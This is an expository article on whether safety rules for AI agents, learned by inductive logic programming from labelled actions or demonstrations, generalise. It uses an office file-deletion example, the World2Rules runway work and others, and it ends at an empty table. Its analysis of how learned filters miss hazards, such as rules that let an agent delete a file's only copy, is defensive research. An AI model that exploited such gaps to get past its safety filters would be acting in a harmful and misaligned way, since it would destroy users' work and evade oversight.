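# Whether symbolic safety rules learned from examples generalise

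## Learning a safety rule from examples

A safety rule for an automated system is a condition that separates the actions it may take from those it may not. People often write such rules by hand, as when an administrator forbids ordinary accounts to change system files. They can also label past actions as safe or unsafe and have a program search for a rule that fits the labels. Inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning that Stephen Muggleton founded in 1991, does this with logical rules and produces a short text that a person can read. Researchers now apply ILP to AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and call other software on a user's behalf.

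A readable rule can still be the wrong one. Many different rules usually fit a handful of labelled actions, and the program is given the labels but not people's reasons for them. Some of these rules express those reasons, while others rely on a coincidence in the examples or just list the examples.

### What an ILP program takes in and returns

The building block of a rule is the predicate, a yes-or-no property or relation. *Deletes* is a predicate of actions: it holds of an action that deletes a file and fails of one that only reads a file. A predicate applied to a particular thing is an atom, and an atom or its negation is a literal. A clause joins literals into an if–then rule. Cropper and Dumančić (2022), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, use this clause to introduce the notation:

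`happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so any person A is happy if A is a Lego builder and enjoys Lego.

An ILP program starts from background knowledge B (facts and definitions that hold whatever the examples turn out to be), a set E⁺ of positive examples and a set E⁻ of negative examples. It returns a hypothesis H, which is a set of one or more clauses. In the standard setting H must meet two conditions:

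- Completeness: for every e in E⁺, B ∪ H ⊨ e. The rules cover every positive example.
- Consistency: for every e in E⁻, B ∪ H ⊭ e. The rules cover no negative example.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so the example follows logically from the background knowledge and the hypothesis together. Cropper and Dumančić work through a case with four people, one of them happy, and six candidate rules. Three of the candidates fail to cover the happy person, two cover someone unhappy, and only the clause above passes. This result depends on the list of candidates. The bare fact that Alice, the happy person, is happy would also have passed if the list had included it.

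Safety rules are usually learned with unsafe actions as the positive examples and safe actions as the negative ones. Real labels contain mistakes, so most ILP systems look for a hypothesis that covers many positive examples and few negative ones, rather than all of the positives and none of the negatives. By default, Aleph, a long-established ILP system, scores a hypothesis by the number of positives it covers minus the number of negatives it covers.

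Most systems also adopt the closed-world assumption, under which anything the program cannot prove true counts as false, so an action that matches no clause of a safety rule counts as safe. A missing fact can make the rule too strict or too lax, depending on which fact is missing. A rule against deleting files without a backup will block a harmless deletion if the record of the backup is missing, but it will allow a command if the log doesn't show that the command deletes anything.

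### Eight actions and three rules that fit them

Suppose an AI agent tidies the files on an office computer. Its owner looks at eight of its actions and labels each one.

| Action | Deletes? | In the temporary folder? | Backup exists? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1: delete the payroll ledger | yes | no | no | unsafe |
| d2: delete the customer list | yes | no | no | unsafe |
| d3: delete a scanned contract | yes | no | no | unsafe |
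| d4: delete the server settings | yes | no | no | unsafe |
| d5: delete a cached image | yes | yes | yes | safe |
| d6: delete a copy of an old log | yes | yes | yes | safe |
| r1: read the price list | no | no | no | safe |
| r2: read the staff rota | no | no | no | safe |

The owner worries about permanent loss, so she wants to stop the agent from deleting anything that has no backup. This is rule B below, but she has not told the program that it is the rule she intends.

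```
Rule A   unsafe(X) :- deletes(X), not in_temp(X).
Rule B   unsafe(X) :- deletes(X), not has_backup(X).
Rule C   unsafe(d1).  unsafe(d2).  unsafe(d3).  unsafe(d4).
```

All three rules are complete, since each covers d1 to d4, and all three are consistent. Rule A excludes d5 and d6 because those files are in the temporary folder, and rule B excludes them because they have backups. Both rules exclude r1 and r2, which delete nothing. Rule C covers only the four actions it names. No single condition would be consistent, because "deletes" alone also covers d5 and d6, while "outside the temporary folder" and "no backup" each cover r1 and r2.

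The columns for folder and backup are identical in all eight rows. From the rows alone, no learner of any kind could work out which of the two the owner cares about. A count shows how much room is left. Three yes-or-no predicates allow 2³ = 8 combinations, and the eight actions occupy only three of them. A rule may label the other five combinations however it likes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 different ways to generalise from the same examples without a single error on them. Rules A and B are two of the 32. They part company over deletions the owner never labelled:

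| New action | Rule A | Rule B (intended) | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file outside the temporary folder, no backup | block | block | allow |
| Delete a file in the temporary folder, no backup | allow | block | allow |
| Delete a file outside the temporary folder, backed up | block | allow | allow |
| Delete a file in the temporary folder, backed up | allow | allow | allow |

Rule A lets the agent delete the only copy of a draft that someone saved in the temporary folder, which is a missed hazard (an unsafe action that the rule allows). It also blocks the deletion of a backed-up file elsewhere, which is a false alarm. Rule C has memorised its examples, so it misses every new hazard, including deletions exactly like the four it lists. A preference for a short description length (roughly, the size of the rules plus the size of a record of their mistakes) would penalise rule C as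 its list grows, but it leaves A and B tied because each has one clause with two conditions.

Rule A is also the sort of rule that experts write. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a program that uses ILP to revise the safety rules of AI agents, gives nearly the same condition as a representative example: block destructive file operations unless they target temporary files. A reviewer who reads Rule A will probably approve it. It may even be the right rule in many offices, which is partly why it is hard to catch where it is wrong.

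### Blocking actions and choosing them

Rules A, B and C are filters, which allow or block an action that something else proposes. A policy, by contrast, chooses the agent's next action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference formally. With S the set of states and A the set of actions, a deterministic policy π: S → A maps each state to one action. A shield, the paper's term for the filter, maps each state to a set of allowed actions, ∇: S → 2^A. If π(s) is in ∇(s), the agent takes that action. If not, it must take an action from ∇(s).

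This kind of filter can work with any agent because it doesn't depend on how the agent makes its choices. However, it can only block actions, not carry them out. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, imagines a delivery robot that crosses a narrow bridge and learns moral rules from case-by-case feedback. A shield can stop the robot from pushing people off the bridge, but rescuing someone who has fallen into the river takes a trained policy. Similarly, rule B can stop the file-tidying agent from deleting a file, but it cannot make a backup first. *AgentGuard* (2026), which derives rules for coding agents from runs that went wrong, partly addresses this limit by adding an "instead" clause to each prohibition that gives the safe alternative.

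Judging actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) gives a small example in which a common type of shield allows one action in a first state and another in a second, but a policy that takes both reaches a bad state with a probability above 0.1. Ma and colleagues give a more familiar case, in which reading a password file and contacting an outside server may each be harmless, but doing one after the other may be theft. A learner could find the right rule in such cases only if its predicates described the agent's earlier actions.

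ILP can also describe an agent's policy. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) use it to learn rules that describe when a trained agent takes each of its actions. These rules can be perfectly faithful to the agent and still describe bad behaviour, because they are learned from examples of what the agent did, whereas a safety filter needs examples of what people think the agent ought to do.

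### Early ethical advisers

The idea of learning norms by ILP is about twenty years old. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, built an adviser called MedEthEx for a single medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores each option from −2 to +2 for how far it satisfies or violates three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. The program uses the differences between the two sets of scores to learn when one option is preferable to the other.

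Anderson and colleagues gave the program only four of 18 possible cases, ones on which they believed ethicists agreed, and four negative examples made by swapping the two options. The program returned four clauses, which in plain language mean that the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would bring any harm or a severe loss of benefit. Anderson and colleagues considered this principle philosophically interesting and judged that it gave the right answer in the remaining cases.

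One clause came from the case of a patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic on long-standing religious grounds, where the right answer is to accept the refusal. The clause sets a minimum for the autonomy difference and none for the other two duties, so the program accepts a fully autonomous refusal however much harm would follow. Many ethicists would agree with that, but the program dropped the other two conditions only because no negative example required them. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other divisions of the space would also cover all the positive cases, and they attribute the form of three of the four clauses to their program's bias toward constraining as few duties as possible. The examples likewise do not determine the choice between rules A and B.

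A later system, GenEth, extended the method to other domains. An ethicist enters cases one by one while the program adjusts its principle (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). In a driving example, six cases were enough to produce a five-part principle for when a car should take control from its driver. If two cases have identical features but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must add a feature or a finer scale to distinguish them.

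Anderson and Anderson tested the principles by putting 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists, whose answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%. About 60% of the questions came from the program's training cases, which it answers correctly by design, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project. The result therefore shows that ethicists mostly accepted the labels, but it is weaker evidence of how well the principles worked on new cases. Wang, Li and Bao (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts*, add that these advisers could not update their rules as new examples arrived and did not deal with conflicts between rules.

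### Why people want learned rules

Ma and colleagues argue for learning safety rules because hand-written ones tend to be either so strict that they block ordinary work or so loose that they miss hazards, and experts cannot keep revising them as agents gain new tools. A neural network trained to spot unsafe actions adapts more easily, but nobody can read off why it flagged a particular action. A logical rule could offer some of that adaptability because it is learned from examples, and an auditor can inspect it. Labelled accidents are scarce, but ILP can learn from few examples, sometimes only one, according to Cropper and Dumančić.

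ILP lets a designer write a requirement in logic and add it to the background knowledge. A learner that strictly respects its background knowledge can then return only rules compatible with that requirement. In deep learning, the same requirement usually becomes a training penalty, which other goals can outweigh. ILP also gives users more direct control over inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to generalise from finite examples, because they decide which predicates a rule may contain and how long it may be. The inductive biases of neural networks are less well understood.

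Learned rules are robust to some changes in the examples but not to others. Renaming a predicate or entering an example twice does not change the meaning of the learned rule, although in some systems the order of the examples affects which fitting rule the search finds first. A single wrong label can do more damage. If the owner of the office computer marks d5 unsafe by mistake, then d5 and d6 agree on every predicate but have different labels, and no rule built from the three predicates can satisfy both conditions. A strict learner must then give up or mention d5 by name, which is a step toward rule C. Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, also describes traditional symbolic systems as sensitive to noise. Phua instead proposes a neural network, pretrained on random logical formulas, that outputs rules for new data without retraining. The training includes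 misleading features whose link with the label reverses between two halves of the examples, so that the network learns to avoid them. In the office example, the folder column's link with the label never reverses, so such a network would have no sign that the column is misleading.

People can verify a learned rule and change it. To verify that a logical rule meets a requirement, a program adds the negation of the requirement to the rule and looks for a contradiction. This is hard in the worst case for both logic programs and neural networks, but it is often easy for a rule of a few clauses. If the requirement is that no file is ever deleted without a backup, rule B passes and rule A fails, with an exact counterexample, the deletion of a file in the temporary folder that has no backup. An editor can then repair rule A by adding a clause, whereas a neural network would need further training,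 with less predictable side effects. However, someone has to state the requirement, and an owner who could have stated it at the start would have had little need to learn rule B.

That difficulty suggests using ILP more modestly, to draft specifications. People who cannot define safe behaviour can often recognise it, so they can supply examples from which the program proposes a rule. They then read the rule, test it against cases it brings to mind, and correct it before handing it to whatever system will enforce it. On this view, the rule's readability helps only if someone uses it to check what the owner meant, for example whether they meant the folder or the backup.

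Several limitations call for caution about the wider case. Inductive logic programming (ILP) works best on data that is already symbolic, and it lags far behind neural networks on most other tasks, including those that start from images or sound. A software agent's commands are more promising because each leaves a structured record, but someone must still write the code that decides whether a given command "deletes". Human values are hard to express in logic because people disagree about them and apply them differently in different contexts. Systems that allow for noise or use probabilities may only favour a requirement that a strict system would enforce. Combining ILP with neural networks lets it handle more kinds of data but tends to sacrifice some of the properties that made it attractive. A designer who restricts the permitted rules far enough has more or less written the answer by hand,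 and the result is as brittle as other hand-written rules.

### How a rule that fits can fail

A rule can satisfy both ILP conditions and go wrong afterwards for three separate reasons, which call for different remedies.

The examples may be too few, or too alike, to single out the intended rule. Wang and colleagues include a small case from a chatbot meant to support teenagers. The only example is a user who is sad and wants to die, and the right response is to restrain her. The learner returns the shortest rule that fits, which is to restrain anyone who is sad. It adds the wish to die to the rule only after it is given a second user, who is sad about losing a job and needs encouragement. In the office computer example, another hundred deletions like d1 would not change the learned rule, but rule A would no longer fit if the owner labelled the deletion of an unbacked file in the temporary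 folder as unsafe.

Neural networks have this problem on a larger scale. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave very differently in use. The paper reports this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics, among other fields. It treats the problem as distinct from a structural mismatch between the training data and the setting where the model is used.

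Such a mismatch is the second way to fail, and it can arise however many examples there are. If the office backs up its temporary folder every minute and backs up nothing else, rules A and B agree on every action the agent could take, so no set of labelled cases can distinguish them. If an administrator later switches that backup off, rule A starts to miss hazards, even though neither the rule nor the agent has changed. Rule B still works after this change but might fail after another. For example, if the agent acquires a tool that overwrites files, it can destroy a document without deleting anything, and rule B will allow it.

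The remaining failure comes from errors in the labels or the predicates. Suppose *has_backup* holds whenever a backup file exists, even if that file is empty or a year old. Rule B is then worded as the owner would want, but it lets the agent destroy work that nobody can restore. If she used the same backup list to label her examples, the labels contain the same mistake, and so will any held-out cases she labels the same way. A missing predicate causes a similar failure. Without a predicate for backups, the learner would still fit all eight actions with rule A and report no problem. GenEth's check for contradictions would expose the gap as soon as the owner labelled deleting a file with no backup inside the temporary folder as unsafe, or deleting a backed-up file outside it as safe, but the eight actions include neither case.

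## Choosing and labelling the examples

Every label eliminates some candidate rules. An unsafe case eliminates the rules that fail to cover it, so the learner has to widen its rule by dropping a condition from a clause or adding another clause. A safe case eliminates the rules that cover it, so the learner has to narrow its rule by adding a condition or removing a clause. Popper, an ILP system that Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel published in 2021, uses this difference to prune its search. If a candidate misses an unsafe example, Popper also skips every more specific version of that candidate, because those would miss the example too. If a candidate covers a safe example, Popper skips every more general version.

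Safe and unsafe examples are of little use without each other. If the owner of the office computer had labelled only the four unsafe deletions, the rule "every action is unsafe" would fit, and if she had labelled only the four safe actions, a program could conclude that nothing is unsafe. A safe example is also more informative when it closely resembles an unsafe one. The safe deletions d5 and d6 differ from d1 in both folder and backup. A safe deletion that differed from d1 only in having a backup would show that backups matter.

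### Learning prohibitions from demonstrations

Unsafe examples are hard to collect because producing one can mean doing real damage, such as deleting a payroll ledger. One alternative is to record a careful person at work and infer what they avoid. But such a record contains only safe cases, and many rules fit those, from one that forbids nothing to one that forbids everything the person didn't do. The person may have kept the payroll ledger because deleting it would be wrong and an empty file because deleting it would be pointless, but the log records only that neither was deleted.

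An assumed goal can separate the two. If deleting something would have served the owner's purpose and she still didn't do it, something probably stopped her. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a calculation. They take as known a reward R(ξ) for each trajectory ξ (a whole sequence of states and actions) and model a person who tends to choose rewarding trajectories but doesn't always pick the best. Under a set of constraints C,

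P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C) if ξ violates nothing in C, and 0 otherwise,

where Z(C) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over every trajectory that C still permits. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so the only way to make the demonstrations more probable is to make Z(C) smaller. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probable behaviour without removing any demonstration.

Suppose the owner wants to free disk space and each demonstration is a single deletion. Deleting an old video archive earns 3 points, deleting a folder of logs earns 1, and deleting an empty file earns −3 because it wastes a step. She deletes the logs every time. With no constraint, the model assigns that choice a probability of e¹ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁻³), or about 12%. Forbidding the archive raises the probability to 98%, while forbidding the empty file leaves it at about 12%. The learner therefore infers that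 deleting the archive is forbidden, but gets almost no evidence that deleting the empty file is.

Forbidding both, however, raises the probability to 100%. Scobee and Sastry point out that this problem is general, because a learner that may forbid any combination of states and actions will always do best by forbidding everything absent from the demonstrations. They therefore add one simple constraint at a time and stop when the next one would bring predicted and observed behaviour closer by less than a set threshold. They measure the gap by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and use a threshold of 0.1. In the disk example, forbidding the archive reduces the gap by about 2.1 and forbidding the empty file would then reduce it by only 0.02, so the learner forbids only the archive.

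The researchers tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. The constraints it found were real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. The omission is harmless on this task, but the constraints would miss a hazard if someone reused them for a goal in the upper left. Fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold produced more false constraints. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, and the researchers estimated the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle, but it marked only some of the cells the obstacle covered, along with three outside it.

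All this depends on having the right goal. If the owner keeps the video archive out of fondness, or has forgotten that it exists, the calculation will still forbid deleting it. A program can't just work out her goal from the same recordings. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both what a person wants and how that leads to their behaviour, so a method must assume the second or learn it from other data. Using several demonstrators may help with personal quirks. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, note that earlier methods typically assume everyone has the same objectives, and propose a method that separates shared constraints from individual preferences.

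Learning from demonstrations of different tasks also helps. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) used expert routes to ten destinations to teach a simulated robot where the walls of a maze were. Learning from one destination produced false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them didn't work either. A single constraint trained on all ten sets of routes came close to the real maze, because a corridor that is useless for one destination is often the way to another. Recovering a constraint exactly requires strict conditions, so Kim and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee that, with enough tasks, the learned constraint works well on average for new tasks of the same sort.

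Even ideal demonstrations don't reveal whether a state is itself a failure or only makes failure unavoidable. A driver who avoids hitting trees also avoids every position and speed from which she would be bound to hit one. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the set of failures from the larger set that includes these states, and that under idealised assumptions the learner recovers the larger set. In their simulations, that set was larger for a sluggish car than for an agile one avoiding the same obstacle, so a rule learned from the sluggish car would restrict the agile one unnecessarily. Something similar could happen in an office. If a nightly job empties a certain folder and a file's owner can't stop it, she will never move the file there without a backup. An agent learning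 from her log couldn't tell whether the move itself is the problem, so even if it could stop the job, it might learn a prohibition it doesn't need.

### Making unsafe examples without accidents

An ILP program needs cases labelled unsafe, and the same reasoning about goals can supply them. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) describes an early version, which samples trajectories that serve the goal better than the demonstrations and treats them as unsafe. Each sampled trajectory must break the unknown constraint at some step, but the label doesn't identify which one. The method therefore looks for a forbidden region that every sampled trajectory enters and no demonstration does.

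Baert, Leroux and Simoens, in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, use generated cases to learn a readable rule. They first train an agent to pursue the goal without constraints, then find states that it visits but the experts avoid, and label them as likely to be unsafe. In a simple navigation task, their program returned the rule `x < 10.9 and y > 7.6`. The area shared by the region this rule describes and the true forbidden region was 86% of the area the two cover together.

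Baert and colleagues also tested what happens when some of the "experts" ignore the constraint. The overlap fell to 0.81 with 10% of trajectories from violators, 0.67 with 20% and 0.40 with 30%. They consider the method robust up to 20%, which seems generous given the drop to 0.67. At 20%, the rule's lower boundary had moved from 7.6 to 4.4, so the rule forbade more ground than before. At 30%, the boundary jumped to 13.8 and the rule no longer covered most of the hazard. Scobee and Sastry's method cannot learn a constraint that even one demonstration violates.

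Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, connects this kind of inference to ILASP, an ILP system. In each round, the program infers a constraint from the demonstrations and turns it into positive and negative examples. ILASP generalises these into a rule, which the program applies to the simulated agent before inferring the next constraint. The traffic experiments use this method to learn rules such as stopping at red lights and giving priority to traffic from the right.

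The most recent work tries to assume less about the environment. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn a model of the system's motion from safe demonstrations. They then use the model to generate unsafe examples, which are nearby behaviours that would have earned more reward. Nobody has to carry out a violation, even during training. The method also uses a condition from optimisation theory. If a demonstrator could increase the reward r by a small change in some direction but doesn't, a constraint c ≤ 0 must be preventing it. Ignoring the system's motion, this means ∇r = λ∇c, where λ can be positive only at the edge of the permitted region, where c = 0. The main setting still assumes the reward is known, so a mistaken reward would produce mistaken unsafe examples here too.

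### Choosing the next case to label

When a person is available to answer questions, a program can ask about a case on which the remaining rules disagree. Suppose the learner on the office computer is limited to rules that block only deletions. Four of the 32 ways to generalise from the eight actions are left: rule A (outside the temporary folder), rule B (no backup), a rule that blocks whatever either blocks, and a rule that blocks only what both block.

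| Deletion to label next | A | B | A or B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the temporary folder, no backup | block | block | block | block |
| In the temporary folder, no backup | allow | block | block | allow |
| Outside the temporary folder, backed up | block | allow | block | allow |

Labelling the first row would not eliminate any rules. The second row divides the rules evenly. When the owner labels an unbacked deletion in the temporary folder as unsafe, she eliminates rule A and "A and B". Rule B and "A or B" still give different answers for the third row, so when she labels a backed-up deletion outside the folder as safe, only rule B is left. Each answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so narrowing n rules to one takes at least log₂ n answers, which is two for these four rules and five for all 32.

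Waiting for such cases to turn up can take much longer. If each of the two informative deletions makes up one action in a hundred, the owner would have to label 150 actions on average to see both. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) applies the same idea to demonstrations, choosing start and goal conditions so that the next demonstration will reduce uncertainty about the constraint. In the office, that could mean asking the owner to free space on a disk where the quickest method is a deletion that some of the rules allow and others forbid.

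In a robotics experiment reported in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) used Popper to learn rules for building towers of blocks, including which material belongs at each level and where a tower may stand. Popper needed 243 positive and negative examples on average to recover the rules exactly, but 77 were enough when the researchers picked them by hand so that each illustrated more of the constraints. However, the researchers had generated the data from a rule set they already knew. An owner who can't state her rule can't pick examples that way, but she can compare the surviving rules without knowing the right one.

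The number of examples needed also depends on how many candidate rules there are. In *Exploring ILASP Through Logic Puzzles Modelling*, Dreossi found that ILASP could learn the rules of the n-queens puzzle, in which no queen on a chessboard may attack another, from one positive and one negative example per constraint, or six examples in all. But Dreossi had also given the program only six candidate rules.

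Asking about cases where the candidate rules disagree can miss a distinction that none of the rules can express. If the office program had no predicate for backups, it would be choosing between rule A and a rule that also blocks reading files in the temporary folder. It would ask the owner about reading temporary files, get a sensible answer and stop with rule A, without ever asking about backups. New labels don't rule out memorising either, since a list like rule C just gets longer. The wording of the question can also change the answer. The owner might call it safe to delete "an unbacked temporary file" while thinking of a browser cache, but answer differently if the program showed her the only copy of a colleague's draft.

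### World2Rules and runway incursions

Aviation has a long written record of things going wrong. Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026), in *World2Rules*, use it to learn rules for recognising runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. Their unsafe examples come from incident and crash reports, and their safe ones from recordings of routine traffic at airports. A language model reads each report, a vision-language model reads airport images with the aircraft tracks drawn on them, and both write down what they find as logical facts. Experts fixed the 13 predicates in advance. Popper then learns when two aircraft are in a potential collision. One of the 15 rules it ended up with is:

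`collision(V0,V1) :- landing_runway(V1,V2), cross_runway(V0,V2).`

This flags any case in which one aircraft crosses a runway while another is landing on it.

The safe labels rest on the assumption that routine traffic is safe, which is much like the assumption behind demonstrations. If the recordings included an unreported near miss, it would be labelled safe and make the rules narrower.

The extracting models also make mistakes, so World2Rules filters their output at four levels:

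1. It checks that the facts from each source are well formed and make sense. If they fail, it repeats the extraction, and after three failed attempts it discards the source.
2. It pairs each report with one routine scene and runs Popper on the pair. If no rule can separate the unsafe examples from the safe ones, it discards the pair.
3. It adds the remaining pairs to a common pool one at a time, oldest report first, and runs Popper again from scratch after each addition. A pair stays if some set of rules gets every example in the pool right. Otherwise the system removes examples from the new pair until the conflict disappears, or drops the pair altogether. If it has dropped too many by the end, it tries again in a random order.
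4. It counts how many unsafe examples each final rule covers and deletes any rule with less than 20% of the highest count.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 38 separate scenarios containing 44 unsafe and 44 safe examples. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe examples caught). World2Rules scored 94.0% after learning from 300 reports. Rules that the language model GPT-4o wrote directly from the reports scored 70.4%, and a single run of ILP on all the extracted facts, without the second and third filters, scored 50.8%. The single run raised no false alarms, so its score means it caught only 15 of the 44 unsafe examples. The narrow rules it had learned from unreliable facts rarely applied to new cases.

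Recall rose from 36.4% with 10 reports to 88.6% with 300, while precision stayed at or near 100%. The best rules still missed 5 of the 44 incursions.

The comparison with ILP is more informative because both versions used the same predicates and the same kinds of data. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, saw no routine traffic, so its lower score partly reflects missing evidence. The test was also easier than real operation in some respects. The researchers wrote out the facts for each scenario by hand, so extraction errors could affect the training but not the test. They built 10 of the 38 scenarios themselves to represent common and dangerous patterns, and common patterns are the most likely to appear often in the reports. They had also confirmed that a hand-written rule set using the same 13 predicates could classify every test case correctly. The vocabulary therefore didn't cause the five misses, but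 the test didn't include hazards that the vocabulary can't express.

The filters may remove reports of such hazards. The predicates describe a fixed arrangement and leave out how it changes over time. Suppose two aircraft land on the same runway one after the other. This is dangerous if the first has not left in time, but the routine and dangerous versions could produce identical facts. If the routine version is already in the pool, a report of the dangerous one will contradict it, and the third filter will remove the report as unreliable. GenEth would instead have prompted for the missing feature. The order of the reports makes this worse, because World2Rules treats material already in the pool as more reliable than anything new. A new kind of hazard will tend to appear in the latest reports, when the pool is largest and a conflict is most likely.

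The fourth filter can remove a hazard that the program has correctly learned. If the most common pattern accounts for 100 reports, a rule that covers 19 real incidents falls below the threshold. Collecting more reports of the common pattern raises the threshold, so extra data about one hazard can remove the rule for another. The count also doesn't reflect how severe the incidents were. Wang and colleagues prove that pruning cannot make the rules cover any of the safe training examples, but they acknowledge that the pruned set may no longer cover all the unsafe ones. Errors from this step are therefore always missed hazards. The five misses are consistent with this, but they could equally come from types of incursion that the 300 reports didn't include. A cautious user could have an accident investigator read the discarded reports and pruned rules, since someone who knows the field may be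 able to tell a rare hazard from an extraction error, which isn't possible from a count alone.

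## Choosing the predicates and the form of the rules

A learner uses labelled examples to choose among the rules it can express. These rules make up its hypothesis language, which the designer usually fixes before the learner sees any examples. The designer's choice of language creates a language bias, a preference for some generalisations over others that does not come from the examples. If the language cannot express the rule the owner has in mind, adding labelled examples will not help the learner find it.

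### Declaring a hypothesis language

In many ILP systems the designer lists the permitted predicates as mode declarations. In the notation that Cropper and Dumančić describe, a language for the office computer might look like this:

```
modeh(1, unsafe(+action)).
modeb(1, deletes(+action, -file)).
modeb(1, in_folder(+file, #folder)).
modeb(1, has_backup(+file)).
```

The `modeh` line gives the predicate that may appear before the "if", and the `modeb` lines give those that may appear after it. The number is the most times one rule may use the declaration. *Action*, *file* and *folder* are types, which stop the learner from building nonsense such as a test for whether an action has a backup. A plus sign marks an input, which must be a variable that the rule has already introduced. A minus sign marks an output, a new variable that the predicate supplies, and a hash sign marks a constant, the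 name of a particular thing. The learner may therefore write

`unsafe(X) :- deletes(X,F), not has_backup(F).`

but it may not test a file F for a backup without first linking F to the action. This version of rule B separates the action from the file. The simpler version in the table of eight actions works as long as each action touches one file, but "has a backup" becomes ambiguous if a single command deletes two files and only one has a copy.

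The designer also limits the length of rules. In Popper, for example, the designer can set the maximum number of variables, conditions per clause, and clauses. A limit of one condition per clause would exclude both rule A and rule B.

The designer also chooses whether rules can use negation. Rules A and B both contain "not". Without negation, no rule built from the three original predicates fits the eight actions, because *deletes* is the only predicate true of d1 to d4 and it is also true of d5 and d6. A designer whose system lacks negation might add a predicate *lacks_backup* as a technical workaround. The learner could then express rule B but not rule A, even though the examples fit both.

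Recursion lets a clause refer to the predicate it defines. Suppose a file counts as temporary if it lies anywhere below the temporary folder. Two clauses can express this: a file or folder is below the temporary folder if it is directly inside it, or if it is directly inside another folder that is below the temporary folder. Without recursion, the learner needs a separate clause for each depth, and its rule will be wrong about any file deeper than those in the examples. Some systems replace mode declarations with metarules, which are templates such as `P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B)`. Cropper and Dumančić point out that leaving out a recursive template has the same effect as lacking recursion, even when the learner has every predicate it needs.

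The rule language must be restricted enough to keep the search tractable, but too much restriction may exclude the right rule. Cropper and Dumančić call this trade-off one of the major problems keeping ILP from wider use.

### Three vocabularies for the office computer

Suppose the designer supplies *deletes* and *in_temp* but no predicate for backups. A strict learner settles on rule A. If the owner then labels the deletion of a temporary file that has no backup as unsafe, no rule fits all the examples. A learner that tolerates mistakes may still hide the problem. Under Aleph's default score (unsafe actions covered minus safe ones covered), rule A now scores 4 − 0 = 4 and a ban on all deletions scores 5 − 2 = 3, so Aleph would keep rule A and in effect treat the owner's correction as noise. World2Rules, for which Wang and colleagues fixed 13 predicates in advance, would discard the case.

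If the designer also lets rules name particular actions, rule C becomes available. A learner that prefers short rules will still choose rule A or B while either fits, but it can name individual actions whenever the other predicates fail. After the owner's correction, it could keep rule A and add a clause naming the new deletion. The amended rule would fit every example but still allow the next unbacked deletion in the temporary folder. The designer should exclude names that will not recur, such as an action's identifier or exact time, but not all constants, because a rule about the temporary folder has to name that folder.

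Finally, suppose the designer supplies only *deletes* and *has_backup*. With negation and at most two conditions, the learner can write nine single-clause rules. Only rule B fits, largely because the designer has already excluded every other predicate. With 24 predicates and up to three conditions, there would be 17,345 rules. Since each label can at best halve the candidates, singling out one rule would take at least 15 labels, compared with at least four when there are nine rules. But an owner who cannot state her rule needs a vocabulary that includes distinctions nobody has yet identified as important.

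### How many examples a language needs

Learning theory gives a rough price for a larger vocabulary. Let |H| be the number of rules in the language, and let a rule's error be the probability that it gives the wrong label to a new case from the same source as the training cases. The argument has four steps:

1. A rule with an error of at least ε labels one random case correctly with probability at most 1 − ε.
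2. It labels m independent cases correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm).
3. The language contains at most |H| such bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m cases is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, any rule that fits them all has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

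With 24 predicates and negation allowed, there are 17,345 possible rules with up to three conditions: one with no conditions, which blocks everything, 48 with one, 276 × 4 = 1,104 with two, and 2,024 × 8 = 16,192 with three. Setting both ε and δ to 0.05 gives (9.76 + 3.00) / 0.05, which rounds up to 256 examples.

| Language | Number of rules | Examples for ε = δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
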